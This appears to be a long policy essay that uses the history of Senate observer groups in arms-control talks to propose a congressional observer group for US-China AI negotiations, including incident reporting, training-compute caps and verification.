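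The president's party seems to matter more than early involvement. Every Republican who voted supported the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which a Republican president had signed while the working group had little to do. According to the same list, 7 percent of Republicans supported Clinton's test ban, and about a third voted for Obama's New START. The parties also moved apart over these decades, so a president who consulted the Senate in 2009 had a harder job than one who did so in 1985.

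Senate leaders set up observer groups mainly where approval was in doubt, which can make early involvement look less effective than it is. The opposite bias is also possible, because a president who consults the Senate usually cares about the agreement and works hard for it in other ways.

The four rows from the late 1990s are the most informative. Clinton was president throughout, the Senate majority was much the same, and each agreement had some kind of observer group. Yet the Senate approved the agreements on chemical weapons and NATO and rejected the test ban, and Clinton never submitted the climate agreement. Something besides the presence of observers must explain the differences. On chemical weapons and NATO, the administration could satisfy enough senators without asking much of other governments. It could not do so on climate, and it had little time to bargain over the test ban.

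The table shows that early involvement did not guarantee approval and that many treaties passed easily without it. The cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show how many votes early involvement added, if any.

### Did the senators in the group vote differently?

Another way to look for an effect is to compare senators within a single vote, since they all face the same treaty and the same president. If taking part in the talks made senators more favourable to the treaty, members of the group should have supported it more often than other senators in their own party.

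On the INF Treaty, the group's original Republican members were somewhat more likely to vote no than other Republicans. The Federation of American Scientists' list of original members, which has John Warner in place of Barry Goldwater, includes five Republicans. All five were still in the Senate in 1988, and one of them (20 percent), Malcolm Wallop, voted no. Among the other Republicans, three of about 40 voted no, or roughly 7 percent. If Dole and the Republicans who joined later are counted as members, the group's share falls to one in eight. None of the group's Democrats voted no, and only one other Democrat did.

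These percentages mean very little, because a single senator accounts for the whole difference. The treaty passed by 93 votes to 5, so almost everyone in any group of senators would have voted for it, whatever the group did. According to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*, no more than a dozen senators opposed the treaty even before the final debate. At least 28 of the senators who voted yes would have had to vote no to defeat it. That is more than twice the group's original membership, so the group could have decided the outcome only by persuading other senators.

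New START is a better test because Republicans split. All 56 Democrats and both independents voted yes, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*, so only the Republican votes can show a difference. (The list by Kreps and colleagues wrongly gives Democratic support as 90 percent.)

The administration's briefings were also open to senators on the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. The Congressional Directory (2009) lists the first committee's members, and the U.S. Senate's *Making minority party appointments for certain committees for the 111th Congress* (2010) lists the Republicans on the second. Matching those names with the roll call in the Congressional Record gives three sets of Republicans:

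| Republicans who voted on New START | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group members | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Others on the two invited committees | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 6 | 11 | 35% |

Seven of the 22 Republicans who could attend the briefings voted for the treaty (32 percent), as did six of the 17 who could not (35 percent). There is no sign here that an invitation made a Republican more likely to vote yes.

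The working group's own 40 percent looks a little better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten Republicans picked at random from the 39 who voted would include four or more yes votes about 44 percent of the time.

The briefings may still have had an effect. Only about half of those invited came, so attendance lists would show who was briefed much better than committee lists do. One of the 12 on the invited committees, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, joined the Senate only in February 2010, when most of the briefings were over. Members may also have told colleagues what they learned. That would have raised support among all senators, and comparing members with other senators would miss it.

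The larger problem is that the leaders filled the group with committee leaders, known experts and a few prominent critics. Lugar was likely to support New START and Kyl was likely to be difficult, whatever they heard in the briefings. If the leaders had picked members at random, a large difference between their votes and those of other senators would be good evidence that taking part mattered.

Knowing who changed their mind, and when, would be more useful. Sam Nunn is the clearest example from 1988, but his case is weak evidence for early involvement. Although he was a founding leader of the group, he threatened to delay the INF Treaty over the administration's broad reading of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Agreement Faces Battle for Ratification, Senators Predict*. The change that won his support came after the signing.

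### How much could a small effect matter?

Even if early involvement changed few minds, it could have decided a close vote. Suppose 55 senators are certain to support a treaty, 20 are certain to oppose it and 25 are undecided. If all 100 vote, the treaty needs 67 votes, so it needs 12 of the undecided.

Suppose also that each undecided senator independently has a 40 percent chance of voting yes. On average ten of them will vote yes, two fewer than the treaty needs, and its chance of passing is about 27 percent. If briefings and visits raise each senator's chance to 50 percent, the average rises by only 2.5 votes, to 12.5, but the treaty's chance of passing more than doubles, to about 65 percent.

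The effect is this large only when the expected vote is close to the threshold. If the undecided senators each had a 70 percent chance of voting yes, the treaty would already be more than 99 percent certain to pass, and briefings could add almost nothing. If each had a 20 percent chance, increasing it to 30 percent would raise the treaty's chance of passing from almost zero to about 4 percent.

SALT II was probably in this last position. By Time's count in 1979, it needed the votes of 17 of the 20 undecided senators. If each had an even chance of voting yes, the treaty had about a 1 in 800 chance of approval. If each had a 60 percent chance, the treaty's chance would still have been less than 2 percent, so better briefings alone were very unlikely to save it.

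All of this assumes that senators decide independently, but senators actually listen to their party's leaders, to colleagues they trust and to the same voters and donors. At the other extreme, all 25 undecided senators might belong to the opposition party and vote however their leader does, so the treaty's chance of passing would be the chance that the leader votes yes. The table also includes a case in between, where ten follow the leader and 15 decide for themselves.

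| Chance that each undecided senator, or the leader, says yes | All 25 decide independently | Ten follow the leader | All 25 follow the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 29% | 30% |
| 40% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 65% | 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 64% | 60% |

When senators follow a leader, raising each senator's chance of voting yes from 40 to 50 percent adds only about ten percentage points to the treaty's chance of approval, compared with 38 when they decide independently. Ten loyal followers are enough to account for most of that difference. An administration in that position would gain little by briefing the followers and should spend its time on the leader, or on whatever the leader wants.

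Party leaders seem to influence some treaty votes, but their members don't always follow them. Lott, the Republican leader, voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, as did 53 percent of Senate Republicans, and against the test ban in 1999, when 7 percent supported it. The party seems to have followed him, although leaders also count their members' votes before they take a position. Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* points out that 13 Republicans defied their leadership to approve that treaty in 2010. They were a third of the Republicans who voted, and the treaty needed at least seven of their votes to pass.

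### What have the statistical studies measured?

Political scientists have studied treaty and trade votes with more cases and better methods than these comparisons use, but none of the main studies measures consultation itself. Most explain outcomes with factors that are easier to observe, such as a senator's party and voting record, the subject of the treaty, or how long the Senate took.

Ideology and party explain a good deal of how the Senate acts on treaties. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003), in *Policymaking through Advice and Consent*, found that whether the Senate attached conditions to the treaties it considered between 1947 and 2000 depended on the treaty's subject and on the views of the senators whose votes could decide the outcome. DeLaet and Scott (2006), in *Treaty-Making and Partisan Politics*, examined Senate votes on arms control from 1960 to 2001 and found a growing partisan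 divide after the Cold War.

A newer study, *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), combined historical evidence with statistical estimates of each senator's ideology. It concluded that ideology did not fully explain the opposition to New START, and that polarization and electoral politics explained it better. It also found that holding the vote after the November elections let a few moderate Republicans break with their party at less political risk. If that is right, even excellent briefings might not win senators' support when the vote is held at the wrong time.

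Other studies examine why treaties are delayed. Krutz and Peake (2009), in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, found that a third of the Senate or the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee can block a treaty, depending on their ideology. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, thought this didn't explain why some treaties stall even though two-thirds of the Senate would probably support them. They argue that Senate time is scarce. Opponents too few to defeat a treaty can still use up days of debate, which leaders would rather spend on domestic bills.

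To test this, Kelley and Pevehouse collected data on multilateral treaties since 1967 that needed the Senate's consent. On average, a treaty took about two years to reach the Senate and another two to complete the process, and a quarter of those the United States signed never completed it. Presidents with more support in Congress were less likely to send treaties to the Senate, because they could pass more domestic laws and each day of Senate time was therefore worth more to them.

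If Kelley and Pevehouse are right, early involvement might help a treaty reach a vote, an effect that vote counts would not show. Members whose objections were answered during the talks might need less time on the floor, and leaders would then be more willing to schedule the treaty. The Senate's quick approval of Finland and Sweden joining NATO in 2022 is consistent with this, but the war in Ukraine explains it at least as well. Kelley and Pevehouse did not test the idea.

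Presidents can also avoid a Senate treaty vote by using an executive agreement instead. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that in his first three years Obama used executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less. This matters for any study of early involvement because the Senate receives only the treaties a president thought worth submitting.

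*Fast-Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2012) examines how members of Congress voted on granting fast track, under which Congress is consulted early and then votes on the agreement without amendments. A member's vote depended on their constituents' trade interests and on how those interests compared with those of the rest of Congress. This helps explain who accepts that bargain, but the study was not designed to show whether consultation makes the later agreement more likely to pass.

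### The price of an endorsement

Kreps and colleagues come closest to explaining what early involvement can do. They use a mathematical model and four cases to explain why Republican presidents seem to get arms treaties approved more easily than Democratic ones.

In the model, every politician wants two things: money for uses other than the military, and an advantage over the foreign rival. A politician's satisfaction is

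(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and f is the rival's share. The number g is how much the politician cares about the advantage over the rival. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

An arms treaty is safe only if the rival can be trusted to keep it. The president knows whether it can, but most senators don't. If a hawkish president proposes deep cuts, senators can infer that the treaty is safe, because a hawk would not want those cuts otherwise. A very dovish president might want to cut military spending even if the rival cheated, so senators can infer much less from his support.

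A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who understands the treaty and is known to be hawkish. That senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about the concession, because the senator would have demanded a much larger one to endorse an unsafe treaty.

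Their cases are two pairs of agreements with Moscow, each pair with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon's SALT I agreements and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty passed easily. Carter came close to trading higher defence spending for votes on SALT II before a series of crises made the concessions he needed to make too large, and Obama promised to modernize the nuclear arsenal to get New START approved. Four cases can't prove the model, and the agreements differed in other ways. The Moscow Treaty required very little of either country. Kyl also never endorsed New START, although most of the bargaining was with him.

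Under the model, one benefit of observer groups may be that they increase the number of senators who know enough to give a credible endorsement, so a president who cannot satisfy one of them can try another. Kreps and colleagues do not make this argument. They also doubt that bringing important members of Congress into a negotiation, as presidents sometimes do, settles those members' demands in advance. The members cannot make a binding promise to ask for nothing more once the president has signed and needs their votes.

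The administration raised its offers to Kyl after signing New START. Even then, after Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November 2010 elections and Kyl called for delay, a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up".

The model does not show whether Kyl had honest doubts or simply wanted to deny Obama a victory, because a very hawkish senator and a very partisan one would behave the same way. Kreps and colleagues say the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In either case, polarization means a Democratic president must concede more to win an endorsement, which gives him more reason to avoid the Senate altogether.

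## What could an equivalent for AI negotiations look like?

A president can most easily avoid Congress when an agreement is nonbinding, and what the United States and China have announced on AI so far appears to be nonbinding. Members of Congress have no draft treaty to study yet, but the talks have barely started, so members could still join before the two governments settle their positions. Robert Byrd complained that the Senate had missed that stage of the climate talks.

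### The talks so far

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments should discuss AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026).

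Xi came to Washington later that week. The two presidents set up the Super Intelligence Dialogue, a series of talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The Chinese one calls the talks the "AI Dialogue", because "super intelligence" is Trump's own name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

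The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Early that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

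The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but records no agreement on military use. A joint declaration with Russia that day, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promised talks on nuclear risks and did not mention AI.

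Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Neither the Reuters report nor the Chinese summary mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An observer on the delegation in Shenzhen, either a member of Congress or an aide with a security clearance, might have been able to tell colleagues whether Xi had accepted a commitment or had only failed to object to one. The dispute over the ABM Treaty began with the same kind of doubt, 13 years after the Senate approved the treaty. The White House's September description of the dialogue includes no role for Congress, though officials may have briefed members privately.

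Two wider negotiations are also starting. The Science Diplomat reports that governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed in November to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The British prime minister's office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human control of AI.

Bessent has been the most prominent American official in the talks with China, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, appeared beside him in New York. The Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees oversee most of their work, but those committees would handle little of an AI agreement:

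- A treaty would go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.
- Rules for AI companies would probably go to Senate Commerce and to House Energy and Commerce.
- Controls on chip exports belong to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs.
- Military uses of AI concern the two Armed Services committees.

Bessent and Greer also discuss tariffs with the same Chinese officials, often at the same meetings. Negotiators could therefore trade a concession on AI for one on something else, and no single committee would see the whole bargain.

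### What members of Congress have asked for

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 other House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 18 September. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists their four aims: shared safety standards and "red lines", a permanent channel for emergencies, measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. None of them concerned Congress's part in the talks. Bessent announced his own proposal for a channel two days after the letter, so he had probably been working on it already.

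Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues went further on 23 September and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They said the talks should cover standards for developing and testing AI, the monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both countries comply. These requests could become negotiating objectives with little rewriting. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when a committee's senior Democrat normally becomes its chairman, so Meeks and Cantwell may soon be able to call hearings on these requests.

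Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have gone furthest. Their bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements for a similar ban. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also make it American policy to use export controls and cooperation with allies for the same purpose. A president would probably treat an order to negotiate as advice, as earlier presidents have. The summary does not mention consulting Congress during the talks or holding a vote on the result.

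Republicans have led several bills on AI and China, but these restrict what China can buy rather than set terms for an agreement. Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the administration to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing exports of certain advanced chips to China. Congress could then pass a resolution blocking the sale. The bill would ban exports of the most powerful chips outright. Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

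Tom Cotton, who organised the 2015 letter to Iran, wrote a bill that would require advanced chips to carry technology that tracks their location. A bill from Pete Ricketts of Nebraska would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. Senate Republicans had agreed to include both in the annual defence bill, which was stuck until after the elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

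The Democrats who wrote the letters and the Republicans behind the chip bills could both vote on an AI treaty. Democrats will have a Senate majority but far fewer than the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty. Even if every Democrat voted yes, they would need 15 Republicans if they held 52 seats, or 12 if they held 55. Republicans have usually supported a Republican president's arms treaties because they trust him not to give too much away. That trust may help Trump less on AI, since many in his party already think he has been too generous with chips.

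### A possible design

Two existing arrangements are useful starting points. One is the National Security Working Group, which came to cover export controls and any other national security subject the party leaders chose. If those powers are still in force, Senate leaders could immediately ask the group to follow the AI talks.

Khawam describes the other, which covers arms sales. Since 1976 the State Department has told Congress about major sales in confidence before giving the legally required formal notice. Committee staff now typically have 20 to 40 days to ask for classified briefings and raise concerns. If the chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee objects, the department generally holds back the formal notice until they settle the matter. None of the roughly 300 resolutions introduced in Congress to block sales has succeeded, so most of Congress's influence comes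 from this earlier stage.

The table combines these practices with older ones in an illustrative design for an AI observer group. The numbers are only examples.

| Choice | Illustration | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers | Twelve senators and twelve representatives, half from each party | Advisory groups under the trade laws |
| Selection | The chairman and senior minority member of four committees in each chamber, plus four members named by party leaders | Arms Control Observer Group |
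| Staff | Eight cleared staff with technical training, two of whom stay with the delegation during each round | Helsinki Commission |
| Company secrets | Staff read them at a secure government site, and members get summaries without company names | Classified files in the Senate's security office |
| Status | Observers with no power to negotiate, and a short list of negotiating objectives in law | Geneva talks and the trade laws |
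| Draft text | Thirty days in confidence before anyone signs | Arms sales |
| Vote | Required if an agreement is binding, needs a change in American law or loosens chip controls | Trade laws and the Iran review act |

The House belongs in the group because a serious AI agreement would have to control what private companies do. The INF Treaty applied to government-owned missiles, whereas a limit on training would apply to data centres owned by companies. The government would need a law authorising it to inspect them and punish violations, and both chambers would have to pass that law even if the Senate approved the agreement as a treaty.

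The four Senate committees could be Foreign Relations, Commerce, Banking and Armed Services. In the House, Foreign Affairs handles chip exports as well as diplomacy, which leaves room for the Science Committee. Committee leaders know the law and will handle the bill, but they are busy and may not include the members whose votes are in doubt. The leaders' own appointments can fill that gap. Cotton would be an uncomfortable but perhaps valuable choice, since he has worked on tracking chips and nobody would suspect him of being soft on China. If he vouched for an agreement's verification, other Republicans would probably listen.

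Technical staff may matter more here than they did in Geneva. A senator in 1985 could understand a limit on the number of missiles without knowing how to build a missile, but a limit on AI training must define a training run so that a company cannot evade the limit by splitting the work into parts. Staff who follow every round might spot a flawed definition, which a visitor who stays two days will not. To limit conflicts of interest, Congress could bar these staff from working for an AI developer or chipmaker for two years after they leave.

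Companies will hesitate to show Congress how they train their models, since nobody could prosecute a senator who revealed a trade secret on the floor. Giving members summaries lowers that risk but makes them depend on their staff. Companies may get closer to the talks than Congress does. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the May and September summits, according to The Straits Times. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said in September that he should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" and that Congress should set policy on chip exports by law.

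Congress can create the group without the president, through a resolution that doesn't need his signature. A law ordering him to seat its members would be constitutionally doubtful, so the group would depend on an invitation, as the 1985 group did. Writing objectives into law does require his signature, or enough votes to override a veto. If he refused, Congress could adopt the same objectives in a nonbinding resolution, like Byrd and Hagel's, which Clinton largely ignored.

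### Four sample objectives

A first list for AI could be much shorter than the one in the trade laws. These four are illustrations:

1. An agreement on incidents should define which events it covers, such as an AI system taking control of computers without its operator's permission. Each government should notify the other within 24 hours of learning of one.
2. The United States should accept a limit on training only if it could detect a serious violation in time to respond, without relying on the other party's word. Both parties should have the same rights of inspection.
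3. A limit on training should first run for three years. By the end of that period, an expert body that the parties set up at the start should propose conditions for relaxing the limit. A party should be able to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.
4. No agreement should commit the United States to loosen its controls on advanced chips unless Congress approves.

The first objective fills the gap that Berkowitz noticed in the September announcement. The second turns the senators' request for technological verification into a test that Congress could apply to an agreement's text. The fourth would appeal to both Warren and the Republicans behind the chip bills, so it could attract votes for the whole list.

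The third follows Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, except that the length of the first period is an example. Finke considers a cap on the computing power used to train an AI, signed by China and the members of NATO. He surveyed comparable treaties, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found that none set out in advance the conditions under which the treaty would end. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. An AI treaty should also state when it would end, because a permanent limit could give up large benefits after the danger had passed.

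Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast a country outside the treaty could catch up. Suppose such a country acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With four months' notice, the countries that signed could leave in time to stay ahead. Most treaties require longer notice. In a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites, only about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

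A short notice period leaves Congress little time to respond if a president decides to withdraw. If the president informed Congress and the other parties on the same day, Congress would have about 120 days. Congress required 120 days' notice before withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration did not give it in 2020. Senators who care about this should write a notice requirement into the conditions of consent or the implementing bill, although a president might still call it unconstitutional.

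### A notice about an AI incident

The first test of the design is whether it works for the kind of agreement most likely in 2027. Suppose American and Chinese officials draft a two-page, non-binding note on how the incident channel will work. Under the note, each government would tell the other about any "serious AI incident" as soon as it can.

A month before officials plan to adopt the draft, the group's staff receive it and compare it with the first objective. The draft does not define "serious" and sets no deadline. That could make the channel useless in an emergency, because each government could decide that its own accident did not count. But a definition that is too broad could also do harm, because a full report of how an American model broke into a computer network would show the other government how to do it.

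Members could therefore suggest that a notice describe what happened and which outside systems are at risk, but not the method of attack. The delegation might accept this, because it concedes little and the Chinese government has the same interest in protecting its secrets. It might also refuse, and the group could then only complain. Congress would not vote on the note, since it is not binding, changes no American law and does not affect chip exports.

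The Case-Zablocki Act might still require the administration to report the final text to Congress, but a note on AI incidents could easily fall under the act's exemption for defence and intelligence documents. In the illustrative design, the group gets the text within five days, whichever department signs it.

The government can report only the incidents it knows about, and many will happen inside private companies. If the final note adopted the 24-hour deadline from the first objective, the government might need a law requiring companies to report incidents to it even sooner. Both chambers would have to pass that law, and companies would probably lobby against it. Members who had followed the talks would understand why the United States needed it. Early involvement could therefore help pass the legislation that makes the note work, even if the note itself never comes to a vote.

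### A limit on training

A binding limit on AI is much less likely in the near future. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has often described AI as a race America must win. But a serious accident or a new president could change American policy quickly, and Congress would then have little time to design a procedure.

Suppose countries open talks in 2028 on capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI system, and Congress has already passed the four objectives. Two of the group's staff stay with the delegation, and the members get a closed briefing each month. Four members, one from each party in each chamber, attend the opening and later take turns attending with the other members.

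Verification would probably take up most of the talks, as it did with the INF Treaty. Cotton's bill would track advanced chips to stop smuggling, but knowing where the chips are would also help the United States judge whether anyone had gathered enough of them for a forbidden training run. Tracking would not cover chips that China makes itself, so negotiators would need another way to count those. They may not be a large problem at first, since Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind.

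The second objective also requires equal rights of inspection. In 1987 that protected the United States from an unfair rule about missile containers. With AI it would mean letting foreign inspectors, or equipment they trusted, into American data centres that hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world. Companies would take their objections directly to Congress, and these could defeat the agreement if they came after the signing. If the group heard them during the talks, the delegation could look for a way to count chips without revealing what the chips were being used for.

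A fixed cap also weakens over time because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms would keep improving AI. If developers became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what would have needed nine times as much computing power at the start. To keep the largest runs from achieving more than they did at first, the countries would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level.

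If Congress had to vote on every such change, the agreement would soon be out of date. But a cap is a number, like a tariff, and since 1934 Congress has let presidents adjust tariffs within limits it set beforehand. It could likewise approve in advance any cap between one-tenth and ten times the original level. The president and the other governments could then change the cap within that range without another vote.

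| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the cap reaches a tenth of its first level |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years |

With a threefold yearly gain, Congress would have to revisit the range about every two years, or roughly once per Congress. Faster progress would require a wider range or more frequent votes. The range would also let the president raise the cap tenfold, which would worry members who wanted a strict agreement. They could ask for a lower upper limit.

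After negotiators finished the text, the group would have 30 days to study it before the signing. The president would then have to choose a legal route for the agreement. Lawyers would dispute whether the law requiring Congress's approval of arms control agreements covers commercial AI, but senators would very probably insist that it does. As a treaty, the limit would need 67 votes if every senator took part, plus ordinary majorities for the law that applied it to companies. As a congressional-executive agreement, it could pass in a single bill, which would need a simple majority in each chamber if Congress had already limited debate in the Senate. Otherwise, the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

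The second route may be harder than it looks, because Congress would first have to pass the limit on debate, probably over the objections of senators who wanted to keep the two-thirds rule. A limit that passed narrowly would also be easier for a later Congress to undo. A president who wants an agreement to last through several presidencies might reasonably prefer to seek 67 votes.

Some Republicans would want something in return, as Kyl did on New START. Obama could promise money for American laboratories without asking Russia. For AI, the obvious concession is tighter control of chip exports, but China objects strongly to those controls and might refuse to sign. The closest equivalent to the laboratory funding might be more money for cyber defence or for government testing of models, which China would have less reason to resist. The group could help by finding out early which concessions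 at home would satisfy doubtful senators.

### Speed, leaks and obstruction

Critics could object that AI changes too quickly for this approach. The talks on New START took less than a year, and the Senate took eight more months. An AI agreement could become outdated in that time. A range for the cap would help if the amount of computing power changed, but not if a new method made computing power a poor measure of what an AI can do. Finke's expert body could warn the governments about such a method, but they might still have to negotiate again. Early involvement could shorten the second vote because members and staff would already know the subject, though there is no good evidence that it has done so before.

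The design would give 24 members and eight staff some access to confidential talks, in addition to the committees' own staff. That is more people than went to Geneva in 1985 but far fewer than under the trade laws, which let any member of Congress read a draft trade agreement. A leak of the American fallback position could lose the delegation a concession. Leaking details of a dangerous model could do more lasting damage, so even the group's staff may not need to see them. Keeping the papers at one site makes them harder to copy but cannot stop people from repeating what they read. Kyl's private memo on the Geneva talks reached a magazine's website in 2009.

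Opponents could also use the group to collect arguments against the agreement. The design limits the harm because the group cannot block a text, and the 30 days keep running even if one member is absent or complains. If several members have enough standing with the sceptics, the administration can turn to another when the first keeps asking for more. Excluding the critics would make the group much less useful, because they could attack the agreement from outside and supporters would learn about their objections later. The design should avoid the practice in arms sales, where a single committee leader can hold up a sale. With AI, that would give one determined opponent control of the talks.

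Members who want strict limits on AI face a less obvious risk. A group that meets officials every month may come to accept the officials' view of what is possible. Members who think the administration is asking for too little should be able to say so publicly, as long as they do not reveal confidential details.

### A president who never asks for a vote

All of this depends on the president needing something from Congress. Trump may be satisfied with an incident channel, a few meetings and a spoken understanding about weapons, none of which requires a vote. If so, a promise of a quick vote is worth little to him. Trade promotion authority, which expired in 2021, had the same weakness.

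Congress could make the president need its cooperation, as it did when it made Obama wait before waiving sanctions on Iran. Chip exports are the nearest equivalent to those sanctions. If Congress banned sales of the most powerful chips to China and China asked for those chips as part of a deal, the president would have to come back to Congress. The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would have this effect, because the president could not waive it. The 30-day notice for less powerful chips is much weaker, because Trump could veto a resolution blocking a sale.

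Such a law would be hard to pass. According to Khawam, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, answered "Correct" to a social media post that called the act an attack on presidential authority. The Senate passed an earlier bill to put American buyers of chips ahead of Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. China also may not want the chips enough to make large concessions for them. Its government has discouraged companies from buying some American chips, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few.

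Funding gives Congress smaller but more dependable leverage. Testing models before release, staffing an incident channel and checking a training limit all cost money every year. When Congress decides how much to provide, it can ask for briefings without claiming a seat at the talks. It should be careful about withholding the money, though, because cutting the budget of the office that receives incident reports to punish the president would leave the country less prepared for an accident.

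China's concern about whether a deal will last may give a president another reason to consult Congress. An understanding that rests on Trump's word could end when he leaves office in January 2029. If China were giving up something valuable, such as a training run, it would want to know whether the next president was likely to keep the American side of the bargain. Members of both parties who had followed the talks could help answer that. China has much less reason to ask about an exchange of views on testing.
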